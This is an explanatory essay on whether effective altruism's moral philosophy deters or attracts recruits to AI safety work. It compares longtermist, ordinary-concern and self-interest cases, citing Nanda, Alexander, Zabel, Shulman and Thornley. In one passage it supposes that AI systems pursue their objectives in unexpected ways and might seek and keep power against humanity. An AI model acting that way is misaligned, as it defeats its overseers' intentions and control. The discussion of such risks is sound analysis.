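# Effective Altruism's Ethical Framing and Recruitment to AI Safety Work

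## What the question asks and how it arose

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways to help others that do the most good, and act on them. It took shape in the late 2000s, largely among philosophers at Oxford. Its members work mainly to reduce global poverty, improve the treatment of farmed animals and prevent catastrophes. The movement's introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, lists research on AI as one of five examples of this work, alongside medical supplies for poor countries and the campaign against factory farming.

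AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. People in the field disagree about what counts as AI safety. The simplest definition includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that this definition fits badly with how researchers and organisations in the field think and talk.

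An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a tenth of the world's people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists tend to rank existential risks among the most important problems, because extinction would kill everyone now alive and prevent future generations from being born.

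Effective altruists did much of the early recruiting for AI safety, and they often presented the work as a conclusion of moral philosophy. Their argument was roughly that people should do as much good as they can, that most of the good at stake lies in the far future, and that AI could destroy that future, so talented people should consider working on AI safety. The question is whether presenting the work this way keeps capable people away, and whether a case that rests on fewer ethical claims, or on the recruit's own interests, would bring in more people who do useful work.

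### How effective altruism became a route into AI safety

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who can relieve another person's extreme suffering with little sacrifice has an obligation to do so, whether the sufferer is a child drowning in a nearby pond or a stranger dying of a preventable disease abroad. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, arguments like this one led the philosopher Toby Ord to work out what he could do with an academic salary. He concluded that by living like a student he could pay to cure about 42,000 people of blindness over his lifetime. In 2009 he, William MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, a society of people who pledge part of their income to effective charities. It had 64 members after a year.

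The concern with AI had other sources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that a humanity spread among the stars could contain so many happy lives that any delay in getting there would forfeit an enormous number of them. Effective altruists who took the argument seriously began to care a great deal about humanity surviving long enough to have such a future. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then interested many of them in AI safety. Another source was rationalism, an online movement. Its central figure, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, was already arguing in the 2000s that an AI far more intelligent than people might kill everyone. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* notes that many rationalists are also effective altruists and that the two groups share much of their thinking. Some people whom EA appears to have recruited may therefore owe their interest in AI safety to Yudkowsky.

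The foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, began to support work on existential risk around 2014. Its staff wrote a report on the risks of advanced AI in 2015, and it made AI safety a priority area the next year. At about the same time, 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that MacAskill and Benjamin Todd had started in 2011, declared AI the world's most pressing problem. Early effective altruists often took well-paid jobs to give the money away, but according to the EA Forum history, money seemed abundant and skilled people scarce once billionaires had committed their fortunes. AI safety in particular had a small funding gap and a large need for technical talent, which gave the movement a reason to look for recruits as well as donors.

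Effective altruism (EA) found many of its AI safety recruits at universities. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe a typical path in which a computer science student with an interest in ethics joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums where members discuss how to do the most good, and ends up building language models at a technology company. EA groups also organised teaching on AI safety. EA Cambridge ran an online course on the fundamentals, and according to *AI safety university groups*, the Harvard EA group wanted a full-time organiser for AI safety alone.

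Many recruits took up effective altruism's ethics before they became interested in AI. In the movement's 2014 survey, 71% of respondents supported work on global poverty, while 54% supported at least one of the far future, AI risk and existential risk. By 2019, 22% of respondents said they had moved to the long-term future or existential risk from another priority since joining. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, an essay by a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, describes a similar path. Catherine came across 80,000 Hours before university, read MacAskill's book on effective giving, joined the Oxford EA group, and became interested in AI safety through arguments with friends she made there who cared about it.

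The critic Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, charges in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* that the movement's founders used poverty from the start to lure recruits to the AI cause. The forum posts she collects show that several prominent members wanted poverty to be the public face of the movement. Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that existential risk "cannot be the public face of EA", and the blogger Scott Alexander advised being "kind of quiet about it" in public. The posts are weaker evidence of a common plan. MacAskill's 2012 remark that newcomers who start with poverty or animals often find the arguments about existential risk convincing is just as consistent with people changing their minds.

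The same posts show that in the mid-2010s insiders had the opposite worry from today's, that talk of AI would put people off effective altruism. Some people did react that way. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, says in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that he found the turn to AI "a little bit off-putting" before deciding that he had been wrong. AI risk later became a subject for newspapers and governments, while effective altruism's reputation suffered. In late 2022 FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange owned by the movement's most visible donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed, and he was soon facing fraud charges. Some effective altruists began to ask whether the case for AI safety still needed the moral philosophy, and some programmes adopted AI safety names.

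The question matters more for AI safety than for the movement's other causes. Someone who wants to fight malaria can join many organisations that have never had ties to EA. But AI safety "grew up inside EA", as one participant put it in the forum debate *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, and for years newcomers had few ways into the field outside EA.

### Four meanings of "ethical framing"

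Imagine a computer science student, Nadia, who is good at finding security holes in software and has read enough about AI to be uneasy. A friend brings her to the first night of a course run by the campus EA group, and she doesn't go back. If a friend says the ethical framing put her off, that could mean any of four things, depending on what Nadia is like.

Nadia may object to the name under which the programme recruits. Suppose she hopes to work for the US government. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that in September 2026 official Defense Department accounts posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that a memo circulated in the White House attacking the movement as globalist and cult-like. Nadia might then accept every argument she heard that evening but not want the name on her CV, in which case a different name on the poster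 would have kept her.

Or she may reject one of the argument's moral premises, a claim about what matters or what one ought to do. EA's official *Frequent questions & honest objections* sets very modest ethical requirements for the movement, namely that helping others matters and that more good is better than less, other things equal. Few people would object to that. But the longtermist case for AI safety depends on much stronger claims. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer recalls some effective altruists holding that the loss of all future generations would far outweigh any short-term concern. The Economist, in a leader reprinted as Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, objects that this reasoning lets even a small chance of extinction outweigh the needs of living people, and that it leaves too little room for keeping promises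 and looking after one's family. If Nadia sends money home to her parents every month, she might agree. She might also conclude that AI safety rests on a mistake if this is the argument for it, although her own unease about AI never depended on that argument.

Two people can accept the same premises and disagree about whether acting on them is a duty or an opportunity. Singer wrote of obligation, and Axios' *Effective altruism* (2022) summed up the movement's early idea as a moral obligation to send $4,000 to Uganda if it can save a life there. The official FAQ now says instead that EA "doesn't tell you what you're morally required to do". What a student hears depends on who leads the discussion. Austin Chen, co-founder of the forecasting site Manifold Markets, wrote in 2020 that longtermism seemed well argued and that he felt "a vague obligation to join in too". If Nadia dislikes being told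 her duty, she could feel the same pull and resent it.

Finally, Nadia may not want to join these people, even if she has nothing against the name, the philosophy or the tone. Ahmed and colleagues describe the field as an "epistemic community", with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights the close-knit networks and shared jargon in their account, and *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports the criticism that the field's ties to EA, longtermism and rationalism have made it ideologically uniform and shut out other voices. The official FAQ acknowledges that the movement is wealthier, better educated and more secular than the general population. If Nadia is religious, commutes and works evenings, she could feel out of place before anyone mentions ethics. The community also attracts people. In the grantmaker's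 essay, Adam joined an AI safety reading group at Harvard, found its members "extremely cool" and made most of his close friends there.

Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. A group can change its name without changing its syllabus, or drop the philosophy but keep the same circle of friends. Evidence about one problem also may not apply to the others. An experiment on the wording of moral duties, for example, cannot show whether putting "EA" on a poster deters applicants.

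### The deterrence claim and the substitution claim

People discussing how EA's ethical framing affects recruitment to AI safety often conflate two claims. The deterrence claim is that the framing keeps away people who would otherwise do AI safety work. The substitution claim is that replacing it with a framing that has fewer moral premises yields more useful recruits. The substitution claim does not follow from the deterrence claim, though it is easy to move from one to the other.

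To see why, suppose that 1,000 students could each hear either an ethical pitch or a plain one, and that we somehow knew which students would do useful work after each pitch. The numbers are invented.

| Students who would do useful work | Ethical pitch | Plain pitch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After either pitch | 10 | 10 |
| Only after the ethical pitch | 9 | 0 |
| Only after the plain pitch | 0 | 6 |
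| Total | 19 | 16 |

The other 975 never do the work. If the ethics repelled even a few of the six students in the third row, the deterrence claim is true. The substitution claim is still false, because switching to the plain pitch would gain six people and lose nine. Testing that claim requires comparing the sizes of these two groups. Stories about people like Nadia can't do this, however many there are, because they all come from the six.

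Comparing only the number of people also ignores what work each person does. The switch would still be worthwhile if each of the six did more than one and a half times as much good work as each of the nine. It would look worse than it does in the table if many of the six drifted into capabilities work (work that makes AI systems more powerful).

The substitution claim could be true even if the ethical pitch deterred no one. All six students might have been indifferent to that pitch but still have been persuaded by a good salary or an interesting problem. With enough such students, the plain pitch would recruit more people than the ethical one.

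A recruiter could also offer both pitches, which could in principle bring in all 25 students. That would work only if each student heard the pitch that suits her and a bad first evening didn't put her off the whole field.

### From hearing of the work to doing it

The table omits the steps between the pitch and useful work. A recruit has to hear of the field, like what she hears, apply for something, stay, and then do work that helps. The share of people who complete every step is the product of the shares who pass each one, so a pitch that doubles the number of people who like it but halves the proportion of them who apply produces no more applicants.

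The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's conferences and supports its local groups, thought about recruitment in a similar way. Its 2018 "funnel" ran from a broad audience through followers, participants and contributors to a core and a leadership. Weiss-Blatt quotes the Centre's view that getting "a few people all the way through" mattered more than moving everyone along one stage. On that view, a pitch could be good even if most listeners disliked it.

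People can drop out at any step for reasons unrelated to ethics, as the careers in the grantmaker's essay show. Max decided in high school that human-level AI was coming and that handling it well was important, but he did not know that anyone was working on the problem. Ryan already cared about AI risk when two research institutes turned him down; he now helps lead MATS, a research training programme. Rachel took a semester off to study AI safety, found that she did not want to do research, went into web development, and later founded a conference on AI. The grantmaker suspects that there is a large gap between liking the ideas and changing careers, and that meeting people at a similar career stage in person often closes it.

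Most of the available studies measure only the early steps of recruitment, such as how convincing people find a message or how many of them click or apply, which researchers can measure within days or weeks. It takes years to find out who stays in the field and whether their work is any good, and there is no agreed measure of useful work in AI safety. No experiment seems to have randomly varied the ethical content of an AI safety pitch and then counted how many people joined.

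Surveys of people already in the field have a different limitation. They can't show how many people the EA route turned away, because they leave out people like Nadia. In 2023 Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. A quarter put a university group among their top four influences, 20% named 80,000 Hours, and 12% named EA conferences. Coefficient Giving funds many such programmes and chose whom to ask, and some of the university groups may have been AI safety groups rather than EA ones. Even so, the figures are good evidence that the EA route brought in a substantial number of people.

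## How many ethical claims the case for AI safety needs

Neel Nanda was working full-time on AI safety when he published *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* in 2022 ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). He was highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, cared more about people alive now than about the distant future, and did not really identify as a longtermist. He thought these disagreements with common EA views had almost no bearing on what he should do. If he was right, recruiters have been asking newcomers to accept moral philosophy that isn't needed to justify the work, and someone like Nadia could reject all of it and still have good reason to join.

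### Three cases for the same work

The longtermist case for an AI safety career, spelled out in its demanding form, goes roughly like this:

1. People should choose careers that do as much good as possible.
2. People in the far future matter as much as people alive now.
3. Other things equal, it is good to bring more people with happy lives into existence.
4. The future could contain vastly more people than are alive today, with lives that are good on the whole.
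5. AI could cause human extinction within decades.
6. Work on AI safety makes that less likely.

Philosophers dispute the claim that it is good to create happy people more than any of the others. It follows from total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing, added up over everyone who ever lives. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, explains that on this view, creating someone who has fifty happy years is just as good as adding fifty happy years to the life of someone who already exists.

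According to person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and nobody is worse off for never having existed. Extinction would still be terrible on these views because it would kill eight billion people, but the absence of later generations would not make it any worse. The strictest versions count only people alive now.

Longtermism doesn't require total utilitarianism. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* points out that longtermist philosophers have restated their view to avoid that commitment. Floris (2026) argues that respecting the rights of distant future people should be a key moral priority even if they are not our moral equals. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, gives reasons to care less about far-future people than about our contemporaries, but still thinks we should plausibly do much more for the far future than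 we do. The demanding version of longtermism matters here because Nanda often saw it in introductory EA material.

The case from ordinary concern includes no claims about future generations. Its premises are that it would be very bad if everyone now alive died, that AI might kill them, and that AI safety work makes this less likely. Only the first is a moral claim, and almost everyone accepts it.

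The case from self-interest needs no moral premise, because it relies only on Nadia's wish to stay alive. But it needs the much stronger factual premise that her work would lower her own risk of death enough to outweigh whatever she gives up for the career.

### Nanda's argument

Nanda thought most of what effective altruists recommend in practice would be justified if either AI had at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime or an engineered pandemic had at least a 0.1% chance of doing so. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which is serious on almost any moral view.

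He called the claims "really weird" and said that newcomers were right to be sceptical. That was why he left out the philosophy. When an argument is long and strange, each further claim is "a new point where you could lose people", so a recruiter should make only the claims that the conclusion needs.

Nanda's case for at least a 1% chance of extinction from AI begins with the human brain. Evolution produced it through a very inefficient search, with limited energy and a skull that had to fit through the birth canal. Engineers can plausibly do better, and nothing suggests that human intelligence is the upper limit. People might then be to AI what gorillas are to people. We bear gorillas no malice, but they survive mainly because we want them to. It is also hard to specify the right objective for an AI system, and systems often find unexpected ways to achieve the objective they have. Nanda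 worried most about a system that was better than people at important tasks, could make and carry out plans, and understood how to gain and keep power, since such a system might have reason to compete with humanity. He put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20%, well above the 1% threshold he argued for.

As Lifland (2022) noticed in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Nanda gives no estimate of how much anyone can reduce the risk. If AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone and no research could change that, the risk would not be a reason to do the research. Nanda's shorter case therefore needs the claim that safety work helps, just as the longtermist case does.

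Nanda's case also needs the claim that a small reduction in the chance of a disaster is worth a large effort, even though the effort will probably prove unnecessary. He acknowledges this and says it is reasonable to disagree. He argues that people already accept something similar about bridges and planes, for which a 0.1% chance of failure would be far too high. These two claims make his case longer than the slogan in his title, but neither concerns future generations.

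### "You and everyone you know"

Several people, including Nanda, made this point in 2022. In April, about two months after Nanda's post, Alexander (2022), in *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"*, complained that much EA discussion of AI started by asking people to value their descendants in the year 30,000 as much as themselves. He cited the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. On those dates, he wrote, unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) might kill "you and everyone you know". Listeners could see why that mattered without any philosophy, and their objections would then be about whether the danger was real, which was the question that most needed settling.

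Alexander also argued that longtermists and thoughtful people with shorter horizons seldom disagree in practice. To find a case where they would, he had to invent a choice between saving a billion people from poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives. Someone who counts only the living would be indifferent, while a longtermist would much prefer to prevent the war. Alexander doubted that anyone ever has the chance to save a billion people from poverty with certainty. He added that philosophers whose real motive is longtermist should say so.

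*My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, by the pseudonymous AI safety worker AISafetyIsNotLongtermist (2022), made the point in terms of one person's risk of death. It combined Cotra's forecast with the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that advanced AI, if it arrived, would have a 7.9% chance of ending in existential catastrophe. For a 23-year-old man in Britain, this gave a 3.7% chance of dying from AI within 30 years, compared with 5.3% from all natural causes. If he did die in that period, the chance that AI would be the cause was therefore 3.7 out of 9, or 41%.

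The 41% sounds more alarming than the 3.7%, but both come from the same calculation, and the 41% is high mainly because few young men die of any cause. The calculation also treats every existential catastrophe as fatal, although Carlsmith's term includes futures in which people survive but lose control to AI. The author later conceded that the calculation also wrongly ignored wars and pandemics that kill many people without threatening extinction.

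In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue more carefully from the interests of people alive now. They apply standard cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies use for road safety and pollution rules, to a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They estimate that the package would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people.

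With fewer than nine billion people in the world, such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people. Lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 lives in expectation across a population of 330 million. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, saving them is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole benefit arrives only after ten years and discount it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, which is enough to justify the cost of the package for their sake alone.

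The arithmetic is right, and most of the assumptions make the conclusion harder to reach. The exception is the 0.1-point estimate, which rests on the authors' judgement. The package would no longer be worth its cost if the true figure were below about 0.06 points, or 0.08 counting only people already alive. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in listed costs, most of which is for pandemics. By the same method, spending $10 billion on AI would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 65,000.

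Shulman and Thornley also think the longtermist argument leads to conclusions that voters would never accept. If the loss of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people today for tiny reductions in existential risk. A student choosing a career can run into the same problem. After accepting the premise, she may wonder how much she is allowed to keep for herself, and then reject the premise.

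### What an extra premise costs

Suppose an argument needs three premises, and 60% of listeners accept each one independently of the others. Of 1,000 listeners, 600 accept the first premise, 360 accept the first two, and 216 accept all three, so about 22% accept the whole argument. A pitch that needed only one of the premises would convince 600.

People's beliefs are rarely independent in this way. If the same 600 people accept all three premises, as many people accept the whole argument as accept any one premise. If every listener rejects at least one premise, which is possible when 400 people reject each, nobody accepts the whole argument. The true share could therefore be anywhere from zero to 60%.

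Among people who come to an EA course, the share who accept all three premises is probably well above 22%. These people have already shown an interest in ethical argument, and someone who thinks future people matter equally is more likely than most to think that creating happy people is good. If 600 of 1,000 people accept the first premise, and 80% of those who accept one premise also accept the next, 384 accept all three.

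The moral premises can deter only people who would otherwise have been convinced. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people believe AI is dangerous, and that the argument includes two moral premises, each accepted by 60% of the 1,000. If all these beliefs are independent, 72 people accept the whole argument, and removing the moral premises raises that number to 200. If all 200 already accept both premises, removing them gains nobody. To find out how many people the premises deter, one would have to ask those who already take the danger seriously whether the premises put them off.

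A moral premise can make a later factual claim easier to accept. Someone who starts out thinking the risk from AI is tiny might ignore the evidence, but believing that extinction would destroy an enormous future gives her a reason to examine it.

Multiplying the percentages also assumes that the argument fails if any premise is rejected. That is true of "you should care about the year 30,000, and therefore about AI", but not of the pitch that AI could kill everyone alive, and that this would be even worse if you also care about the generations who would have followed. A listener with no interest in future generations can ignore the second half. If three independent reasons were each enough on their own, and 60% of people accepted each one, 936 out of 1,000 people would accept at least one.

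Nanda and Alexander both describe pitches that open with philosophy and seem to rely on it. They know the movement well, but neither counted how many pitches take this form, and some longtermists already favour a different order. Lifland, who thinks the case for prioritising AI may depend on valuing future people, would introduce the risks before the word "longtermism" and then explain that the long future is part of the reason to care about them. A commenter on his post thought Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* followed much the same strategy.

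### What self-interest can justify

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nadia expects to live another 50 years and that her career in AI safety would lower the chance of everyone's death by one in ten million. Fifty years is about 26 million minutes, so the career is worth about 2.6 minutes of life to her. It is worth much more if she also counts other people's lives.

| Whose lives Nadia counts | What her career is worth |
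| --- | --- |
| Her own | 2.6 minutes of life |
| Her own and those of 20 friends and relatives her age | 55 minutes of life |
| Those of 330 million Americans | 33 expected lives |
| Those of all 8 billion people | 800 expected lives |

The expected number of lives saved is the number of lives at stake multiplied by the probability of saving them. Nadia's work would almost certainly save no one, but it would have a one in ten million chance of saving everyone.

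The selfish case for the career fails under any plausible numbers. For the career to be worth even one extra year of life to her, Nadia would have to lower the risk by two percentage points, 200,000 times as much as in the example. A head of state or the chief executive of a leading AI company might have that much influence, but a new researcher does not. Even if surviving the arrival of advanced AI meant living for another thousand years, the risk reduction in the example would be worth less than an hour of life to her. But concern for strangers who are already alive is enough to make the career worthwhile, without counting anyone unborn.

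Self-interest can justify supporting a safety policy, but it rarely justifies spending a career lobbying for one. The package that Shulman and Thornley propose would cost about $1,200 per American over the decade, and by their conservative estimate it is worth nearly $1,600 to each American already alive. A purely selfish voter should therefore be glad to pay her share. She has no reason to spend her career lobbying for the package, since the sacrifice would be hers and nearly all the benefit would go to strangers. Shulman and Thornley write that "working for a safer world is in few people's self-interest", and they conclude that the lobbying will fall to people who are willing to make sacrifices for others, a role that they think suits longtermists well.

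Nadia gets pay, status and interesting problems whether or not she changes anyone's chance of survival. These benefits can be enough to make an AI safety job her best option, but building more powerful AI systems can offer them too, so they give her no particular reason to choose safety. They may do more to keep her going once she has another reason to choose it. Nanda says he is more easily motivated by intellectual satisfaction and by being around people who admire the work than by the thought of reducing a small probability of disaster.

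A person's wish to live can also lead them to favor faster AI development. In a reply to Alexander's post, MacAskill worried that people who are not longtermists might hear how important AI is, decide that the possible benefits to themselves outweighed the risk, and try to speed it up. Someone who is old or seriously ill might accept a fair chance of catastrophe in return for a cure that arrives in time.

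These limits apply to fear as a reason for taking the job, but fear can still get someone's attention. The pseudonymous author who compared AI with other causes of death did not think the comparison justified working on AI safety for purely selfish reasons, because one person's effect on the risk is so small. In later comments, the author called the title an "emotionally visceral" way to show that the problem affects people alive today, and said that consequentialist reasons (the good the work would achieve) justified the work. Nadia might click on the post because it frightens her, decide that the risk is real, and take up the work because she doesn't want eight billion people to die.

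Using fear in this way is honest if the probability is the recruiter's best estimate and the recruiter then gives the real reason for the work. It becomes misleading if Nadia leaves believing that a career in AI safety will noticeably improve her own odds. Lifland doubts the selfish argument makes sense even on its own terms, since people who care only about themselves or their families would probably do better to enjoy the time they have. Some readers of the "die young" post also worried about its effect on young people who were already anxious about death, and the author shared their concern.

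### What the shorter case gives up

Leaving out future generations changes how bad extinction is compared with other disasters. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion, and extinction would kill another 80 million. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?* explains that someone who counts only the present generation must think the step from peace to the 99% war is far worse than the step from there to extinction. Parfit thought the second step was far worse, because extinction also prevents every later generation.

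Which projects look worthwhile depends on whether we count future generations or only people now alive. A longtermist would value refuges where a few thousand survivors could rebuild civilisation, but these would save almost none of the people now alive. Preventing nuclear war looks relatively better if we count only people now alive, since Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5% but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%.

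The case for working on AI depends less on whether future generations count than the case for working on nuclear war does, at least if an AI that set out to kill people would leave no survivors. In a 2022 Twitter exchange that Lifland collected, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked whether the danger that AI could kill all of us wasn't a strong enough case by itself. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered that it depends on what AI is being compared with. A terrible engineered pandemic would probably leave some people to recover and AI would not, so counting future generations strengthens the case for working on AI rather than pandemics.

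Nanda is willing to give up the special status of extinction, because the collapse of civilisation seems bad enough to him to make averting it a worthy goal for his life. Alexander, replying to Lifland, said his own longtermism rested on an intuition that extinction would be "extra bad", even compared with billions of deaths. Many people who reject total utilitarianism could share that intuition. But a recruit who cares only about preventing deaths will have less reason to work on some problems within AI safety. MacAskill thinks that, even if nobody died, much of the future's expected value could be lost if AI did what its owners wanted and they used it to make bad values permanent.

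The other objection is that AI safety may no longer be the best use of a career. Lifland roughly estimated the cost of saving one life, counting only present lives: $375 for work on AI, $1,000 for pandemics, $1,250 for nuclear war and $4,500 for global health charities such as bed net distributors. Improving the lives of farmed animals cost the equivalent of $450, though that figure depends heavily on how much an animal's suffering counts. AI is the cheapest, but the estimates are so uncertain that Lifland treats them all as roughly equal.

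The AI figure assumes that $3 billion would cut a 10% risk of extinction by a hundredth, to 9.9%. If the money achieved only a twelfth of that reduction, bed nets would save as many lives per dollar. Lewis had earlier assumed a 1% risk of extinction this century and estimated that reducing existential risk costs around $10,000 per year of life saved for people now living. That is over $300,000 per life, more than 800 times Lifland's figure for AI. Lewis still thought this was better value than much healthcare spending in rich countries, but worse than the best global health charities. The cost also rises as the easy work gets done. A newsletter from 80,000 Hours, quoted under Lifland's post, suggested that the first percentage point of existential risk might cost $10 billion to remove and the next more than $100 billion.

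The same uncertainty affects Nadia's choice. At $4,500 a life, saving the 800 expected lives in the invented example through bed nets would cost $3.6 million. Few people can give that much, so the AI safety career is clearly the better choice. But if her work lowered the risk by only one in a billion, it would save eight expected lives, which she could match by donating $36,000. Counting future generations would settle the choice in favor of AI safety, because even the smaller reduction could then save a great many lives. If she leaves them out, she needs a reasonable estimate of how much her work would help.

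Alexander thought such comparisons were beside the point for most people. He argued that someone choosing between helping to stop everyone she loves from dying and helping to give chickens bigger cages won't consult a table of costs. Lifland answered that recruiters owe a fuller explanation to people who might spend their careers on the problem. If a recruiter puts AI ahead of other causes mainly because of the long future, leaving that out is somewhat dishonest. How much the recruiter must add depends on the claim. A recruiter can tell Nadia that AI safety is an important problem and that she might be good at it without taking any view about people not yet born, but may well need such a view to tell her that it is the most important problem in the world.

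MacAskill worried that the shorter pitch promotes a means rather than a goal. If campaigners persuade people to eat less meat for their health, some will switch from beef to chicken, and more animals will suffer. Similarly, people who join AI safety only because they expect a catastrophe within decades might leave for something unrelated if AI progress slowed, whereas longtermists would look for the next best way to protect the future. He wanted effective altruists to promote both ideas and see which caught on, and cited public message tests as a reason to doubt that existential risk was the more appealing. Nanda accepts that a movement built on his pitch might fail to change direction when it should. He would still teach newcomers to compare causes and think for themselves, but only after telling them about the risk.

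## Arguments for and against selecting recruits by their ethics

A recruiter who opens with moral philosophy selects for people who enjoy it, even if she doesn't mean to, because they are the most likely to come back. Some people who run or fund recruiting think the field loses talent this way. Others think AI safety should look for an interest in moral argument, among other things, even if, as Nanda argued, nobody needs it to see why the work matters.

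### Zabel's memo

Claire Zabel (2023) argued in *EA and Longtermism* that people recruiting for existential risk work should talk more about the risks and less about effective altruism. She led Open Philanthropy's team for longtermist community growth and wrote the first version in July 2022 as a memo for retreat attendees.

Zabel points out that both EA and longtermism require caring about beings people feel no attachment to, some of them in the very distant future. Someone can find this too philosophical, or not to their taste, and still be good at the work. Zabel is thinking mainly of people who say they agree with the ideas and then do something they find more exciting, rather than people who reject them.

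Zabel imagines everyone working on existential risk waking up with no memory of how they got there, then learning that AI might soon kill everyone. She doubts they would decide that the best way to find help was to teach people effective altruism and longtermism. She thinks they would probably just tell people about the danger. She accepts that this was less obvious in 2012, when AI was much weaker, the danger seemed more remote, and people were more likely to need unusual moral views to make it a priority.

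Her explanation of why recruiters kept the EA pitch is mostly psychological. The pitch worked on them, they assume other people are like them, and it brings in people whose company they enjoy. Those who rose in the movement because they were good at philosophy may also be reluctant to adopt a pitch in which philosophy matters less. All of this is plausible, but it doesn't show that the recruiters are wrong, and someone who has fallen out with the movement will have the opposite biases.

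The best evidence in the memo counts against Zabel's proposal. She knew of relatively few people whom the existential risk framing alone had drawn into full-time work on AI or biological risks, though she thought this was less true by 2023. She found the share of people in this work who had come through EA surprisingly large, even allowing for how much recruiting EA had done. That allowance is hard to make, because if nine in ten recruiting events used an EA pitch, nine in ten recruits would come through EA even if both pitches worked equally well. Zabel was comparing the share she saw with the share she would have expected, and she gives no figure for either.

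She recommended keeping the EA route strong, moving a moderate amount of effort away from it for a few years, and trying many other messages in the meantime.

Nick Laing, replying to Zabel, thought that plenty of people would agree with a warning about extinction but that very few would devote their lives to preventing it. He argued that movements that last, such as the civil rights movement and the great religions, have a rich philosophy behind them. He still wanted someone to test the plainer approach and said he would love to be wrong. Vanessa, a technical AI safety researcher who has made reducing the risk from AI her life's mission, also replied. She is not a longtermist, and she cares far more about the people around her than about strangers. She would also take on talented people who simply found the mathematics interesting. Her case shows that lasting commitment doesn't require EA's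 ethics, though a single case can't show how common this is.

### Which pitch is more honest

Zabel was also uneasy about introducing people to EA in general when recruiters wanted and expected them to end up somewhere more specific. A commenter, JBentham, replied that winning people over with reasons the recruiter doesn't find the most compelling can be just as dishonest.

Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, raised a similar objection after several EA organisations replaced "longtermism" with "global catastrophic risks" or similar terms in the names of their funds and teams. He guessed that they did so almost entirely for public relations. He thought it was probably bad to sell people on one reason while wanting them to act on another, unless the recruiter is open about it. Zabel replied that public relations had not been her main motive, and that she had drafted her memo in the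 summer of 2022. Vanessa, who was already in the field for reasons other than longtermism, objected that the charge implies that everyone doing the work is a longtermist and that the other reasons are for outsiders.

JBentham's own solution answers both complaints. A recruiter can appeal to values she doesn't share, as long as she states her own. She can tell Nadia that she does this work for the sake of future generations, but that Nadia needn't agree with her to see why it matters. She then deceives nobody, whichever argument she puts first.

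### Two groups the framing may filter out

A co-founder of the EA group at Microsoft argued in 2022 that the movement's framing turns away people who fear extinction but are not moved by the thought of future generations. The organiser wrote that most people who worry about the end of the world are worried about themselves and the people they love, and wouldn't call that altruism. Many would take up the work only as part of a well-paid, high-status career, and altruists can be awkward about high pay.

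The other group consists of altruists who want to help poor people or animals and find the movement preoccupied with AI. The organiser's talks at Microsoft were about charities that save lives cheaply. The organiser feared that some listeners would look up effective altruism, read mostly about extinction and feel duped, as the organiser's partner had. The proposed remedy was a separate movement against extinction, which could use money, status and the chance to do something heroic to attract talented people.

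Losing people from the first group is a direct loss to AI safety. The organiser named Elon Musk as someone outside EA who took existential risk very seriously. Musk is an awkward example because he later founded an AI company.

Losing altruists from the second group harms AI safety only if some of them would have changed their minds later. The movement's 2019 survey found that many people did. Two separate movements would spare newcomers an unpleasant surprise, but might also prevent such changes of mind. A commenter pointed out that people need to like only one of EA's causes to get involved, and can switch to another later.

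Another commenter doubted that EA was losing many altruists, because anyone who likes its charity recommendations can follow them and ignore the rest. The organiser replied that the altruists people meet in the movement are the ones who stayed, but neither of them had any way to count those who left.

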